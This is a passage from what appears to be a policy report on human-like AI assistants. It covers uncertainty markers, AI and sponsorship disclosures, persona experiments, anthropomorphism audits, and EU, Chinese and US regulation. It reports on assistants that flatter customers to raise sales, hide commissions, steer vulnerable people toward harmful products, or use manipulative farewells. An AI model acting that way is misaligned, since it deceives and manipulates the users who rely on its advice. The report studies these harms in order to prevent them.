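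More detailed signals of doubt can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that marked uncertainty on individual words, on the relations stated in an answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them spot errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They may have assumed that the system had already checked the answer and that anything unmarked was safe. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

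### Disclosing the machine and the seller

Telling people that their adviser is a machine should matter most to those who think it is human. This fits the sales calls described earlier, where disclosure cut purchases sharply. People who open ChatGPT already know it is a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may respond to a fluent system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. If so, a label reading "AI assistant" will do little to make them more careful.

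Disclosures can also fail because of their wording. In the rewriting study, a chatbot claimed in one reply to have been a young teenager between 2008 and 2012, and a participant replaced only the word "teenager" with "AI". The edited sentence disclosed that the chatbot was an AI but still implied that it had had a childhood. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether disclosure alone works.

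Commercial disclosures have had disappointing results so far, although they ought to be more useful because they give users information they probably don't have. In the experiments described earlier, neither "Sponsored" labels on books nor a warning about a robo-adviser's interests clearly changed what people chose, and many people overlooked an advertising disclosure.

People may not know what to do with a disclosure. A shopper who reads "This seller pays us a commission" has a reason to be suspicious but no alternative to the recommended coffee machine. A more useful disclosure might show the best unsponsored machine next to the sponsored one, with both prices. None of these experiments tested that, and it would work only if the company chose the alternative honestly.

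### Personas that encourage people to check sources

Designers might also use an assistant's manner to get people to check its answers. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 57 people, who read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The friendly persona remarked that filtered coffee was "tastier too!", while the scientific one called it "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries.

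Both personas gave the same information in three replies, one of which contained an error. Each reply linked to two accurate pages, one made to look like a scientific journal and the other like popular media. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers expected the scientific persona to seem more certain and so discourage checking.

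Thirty-eight of the 57 participants opened no links. The persona did not significantly affect how many different links people opened, but the researchers report that people returned to the source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = .007). They found no effect of persona on how often people agreed with the assistant, how many questions they got right, or how much they trusted it.

The result for return visits is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. Participants averaged 3.6 visits, but the variance was about 58 because four people made more than 20 visits each. With data this spread out, a Poisson model makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. The estimate also applies to people with high health literacy and a particular attitude to AI, not to the average participant,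 because the model let the persona's effect vary with both.

As the researchers had predicted, the friendly persona led to more checking among people with high health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information). Among people with low health literacy, however, the scientific persona led to more checking. This second group also saw more risk in the scientific persona, rating it 9.10 on average on a scale from 3 to 15, against 8.14 for the friendly one. Some participants found the scientific persona's language hard to follow, so they may have opened the sources because they had not understood the answer. The low-literacy group had only 17 people, split between the two personas, so a few unusual individuals could have produced this pattern.

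Degachi and colleagues suggest that an assistant for people with low health literacy could write warmly when it is confident and coldly when it is not. But this would make the assistant hardest to understand when its answer was most likely to be wrong, and would leave the extra work of interpreting its answers to the people least able to do it. Stating uncertainty in plain words seems kinder and easier to test.

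Another of their suggestions, making answers easier to check, is more promising. For instance, the assistant could show an extract from the source when the user points at a link. Links that nobody opens can do harm by making an answer look well supported. One participant was satisfied because the assistant "also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it". The verification button that Liao and Sundar tested also reduced the effort of checking.

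### Auditing human-like behaviour before release

A developer can't manage an assistant's human-like behaviour without knowing how often it occurs. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automated test called AnthroBench, which looks for 14 behaviours. They include expressing empathy, claiming a personal history and using "I". The test has four steps:

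1. A language model plays a user and starts 960 conversations about friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning.
2. Each conversation continues for five turns, which gives 4,800 replies from the assistant under test.
3. Three other models judge whether each reply shows each behaviour, except for "I", which a program simply counts.
4. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three judges find it.

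The researchers tested four models from 2024, made by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. All four used "I" and validated the user's feelings or views in more than half their replies. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. Once a model had shown one such behaviour, its next reply was more likely to contain one.

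To check that AnthroBench measures something people notice, researchers had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Google's Gemini. Participants rated the version that scored high on AnthroBench at 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness and the low-scoring version at 3.25. This is good evidence that the test predicts perceived human-likeness. The researchers did not measure whether people followed any advice.

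Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) describe FRANZ in *Not What, But How*. This framework labels nine of these cues in individual replies: personal relationships, personal history, relationship status, desires, agency, emotions, validation, empathy and relatability. They left out claims of physical experience, which they thought a judge could not verify from text. FRANZ also labels whether a reply generalises about groups, follows basic rules of good conversation, and speaks as a member of the user's community or as an outsider.

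The researchers applied it to about 1.1 million replies from three small open models to Reddit questions linked to seven countries. Replies written from a community insider's perspective were more likely to contain human-like cues, and the strength of this link varied by country. An audit that used only American questions could therefore miss part of what users elsewhere see.

FRANZ uses a model as its judge, so its labels need checking. Two people reviewed 150 replies and accepted 83 and 87 percent of the labels for the validation cue, and at least 94 percent for every other cue. But most of the cues were rare, which makes high figures easy to reach. If only 2 percent of replies mention a personal history, a judge that never finds one will be right 98 percent of the time. FRANZ also labels one reply at a time, so it can't detect a personality that develops over a conversation. A developer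 could combine FRANZ's questions from different countries with AnthroBench's longer conversations.

### Why an audit should include decisions

Neither test shows whether human-like behaviour changes what people do, and user ratings are a poor substitute for measuring this directly. For example, tailored arguments led more people to change their stock rankings but did not detectably change their trust in the assistant. In the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues found no evidence that warmth or personal references affected people's decisions by changing their trust.

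A better audit would randomly assign people to the planned personality or a plainer one, give both groups the same mix of good and bad advice, and measure how much of the good advice and how much of the bad advice each group followed. It would also need a separate check on whether the personality changes the assistant's advice, because this comparison keeps the advice the same.

Such an audit is expensive. Suppose half of users follow a piece of bad advice from the plain version, and the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent. It would need roughly 1,600 people per version. A large developer can afford that, but a small one probably can't and may have to rely on tests by the company that supplies its model.

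### Whether to restrict human-like design in general

Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, argue that warnings against anthropomorphising AI will increasingly fail because language models now imitate human conversation so well that people can hardly be expected to ignore the resemblance. They see benefits in systems that communicate this well, but also a danger they call "anthropomorphic seduction", which could allow deception and manipulation on a large scale. They ask whether developers should embrace human-like abilities or deliberately remove them, and want designers and regulators to face that choice directly.

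Other researchers doubt that one answer can cover all human-like behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues, who built AnthroBench, recommend judging each behaviour in its context. They consider an assistant's use of "I" relatively harmless, but worry more about it expressing attachment or validating users who hold delusional beliefs. Ferrario and colleagues reach a similar view from 22 studies of the ethics of human-like chatbots, in which the same design can appear as a threat to users and an opportunity for the organisations that promote it. The right approach may also depend on culture, since in the trust-game experiment the same cues seemed to raise trust in Brazil and lower it in Japan.

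The disagreement is largely about whether the danger comes from human-likeness itself or from what companies do with it. The evidence on decisions favours the second view, because giving an assistant a name or a photograph has had little measurable effect, while instructing it to promote a product has had a large one. Freire and colleagues also note that researchers who found manipulative farewells in companion apps found none in an app called Flourish, so a companion can evidently be human-like without pressing people to stay.

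Case-by-case judgement is hard to put into practice, however, because nobody can test every cue in every country before each update, and a company that chooses its own tests can choose favourable ones. Peter, Riemer and West are also right to worry that assistants' abilities improve faster than research on individual cues. A sensible compromise is to set a few general rules, such as disclosure, and require stronger evidence for assistants that advise on health, debt or large investments.

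### European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force for this purpose since February 2, 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems. It covers any sector, so a shopping or financial assistant can fall under it. A regulator would have to prove all of the following:

- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques materially distorted someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
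- The person made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The distortion can be the system's effect rather than its objective, which helps a regulator when a company denies bad intent. The word "purposefully" still leaves room for argument about a model that learned to flatter customers because flattery increased sales. A controlled experiment like the one with e-books could help prove that an assistant changed people's decisions, but harm would be harder to prove, since overpaying for a coffee machine is unlikely to count, though losing a pension might. Under the Act's introductory text, common, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

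Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It could apply to an assistant that steers people in serious debt towards ruinous loans. Fines for breaking either ban can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

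Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule covers most shopping and financial chatbots. It does not apply when the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. A regulator would have to show that users did not receive clear notice by their first interaction and that it was not obvious they were dealing with AI. The regulator would not have to prove that users were harmed or made a different decision as a result. A provider can comply with a plain label and still give its assistant a human name such as David, a photograph and small talk.

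Older laws may be more useful against a hidden commission. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, hiding the commercial intent of a practice is misleading if it is likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase they would not otherwise make, whether or not the harm is significant. For personalised investment advice, EU financial law requires firms to recommend suitable products, whether a person or a program gives the advice. The friendly robo-adviser that offered cautious investors a portfolio heavy in shares would have trouble meeting that standard, even if the investors liked the adviser.

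### China

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, China's internet regulator, published draft measures on "anthropomorphic interaction services". The draft covered AI services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication while engaging users emotionally. A final version reportedly took effect on July 15, 2026.

An ordinary shopping or financial assistant would mostly fall outside that definition, because answering questions about fees or coffee machines is not emotional interaction. An assistant that remembers a user's troubles, comforts the user and then recommends a loan might fall inside it. Whether the definition covers an assistant depends partly on its personality, which is unusual in law and gives companies a reason to keep commercial assistants impersonal.

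The draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. To enforce this prohibition, a regulator would have to show that the draft covered the service, that the service used one of these methods, and that the method led users towards an unreasonable decision. This looks easier to prove than significant harm under the EU's ban, but officials would have a good deal of discretion over what counts as "unreasonable".

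### United States

The United States has no general federal law on human-like assistants. Several states require disclosure, under quite different conditions.

| State law | Is an ordinary shopping or financial assistant covered? | What an enforcer must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California, bot disclosure (in force since 2019) | Yes, when it promotes a sale online | The company intended to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and encourage a purchase |
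| Maine, chatbots in consumer transactions (2025) | Yes | A reasonable consumer could have taken the chatbot for a person, and the company gave no clear notice |
| Utah, generative AI disclosure (2024, amended 2025) | Yes, in consumer transactions | The consumer clearly asked whether it was AI, and the company failed to disclose it. Certain licensed occupations must volunteer the fact when AI gives high-risk personal advice, which can include financial advice |
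| California, companion chatbots (2026) | Usually not, because bots used only for customer service are exempt | A reasonable person could have taken the companion for a human, and the operator gave no clear notice |

California's older law is the hardest of these laws to enforce because it requires intent to mislead, while Maine's requires only a misleading impression. None of the laws restricts an assistant's warmth, flattery or use of a human name once the company has made the required disclosure.

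Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of commerce, including sales by chatbots. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It does not have to prove intent. An assistant that calls its recommendation independent while earning a commission on it would be a fairly clear case of deception, but a warm manner alone would not be.

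The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. An assistant that discloses its commission but relies on emotional pressure would be more likely to meet this test. A company could reply that customers were free to ignore the assistant, so the FTC would need good evidence of how the pressure affected them.

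Financial advice has stricter rules. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally applies to businesses that give personalised investment advice for pay, including robo-advisers. These businesses owe clients a duty of care and loyalty and must disclose significant conflicts of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can win some cases over an undisclosed conflict by proving negligence, without having to prove that the adviser intended to defraud clients or that a client lost money.

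It is less clear when a general-purpose chatbot becomes an investment adviser. A chatbot that explains index funds probably does not qualify. One that examines a user's accounts and recommends particular investments is much more likely to, especially if the user pays for the service. But the SEC would first have to establish that the company behind the chatbot is legally an adviser.
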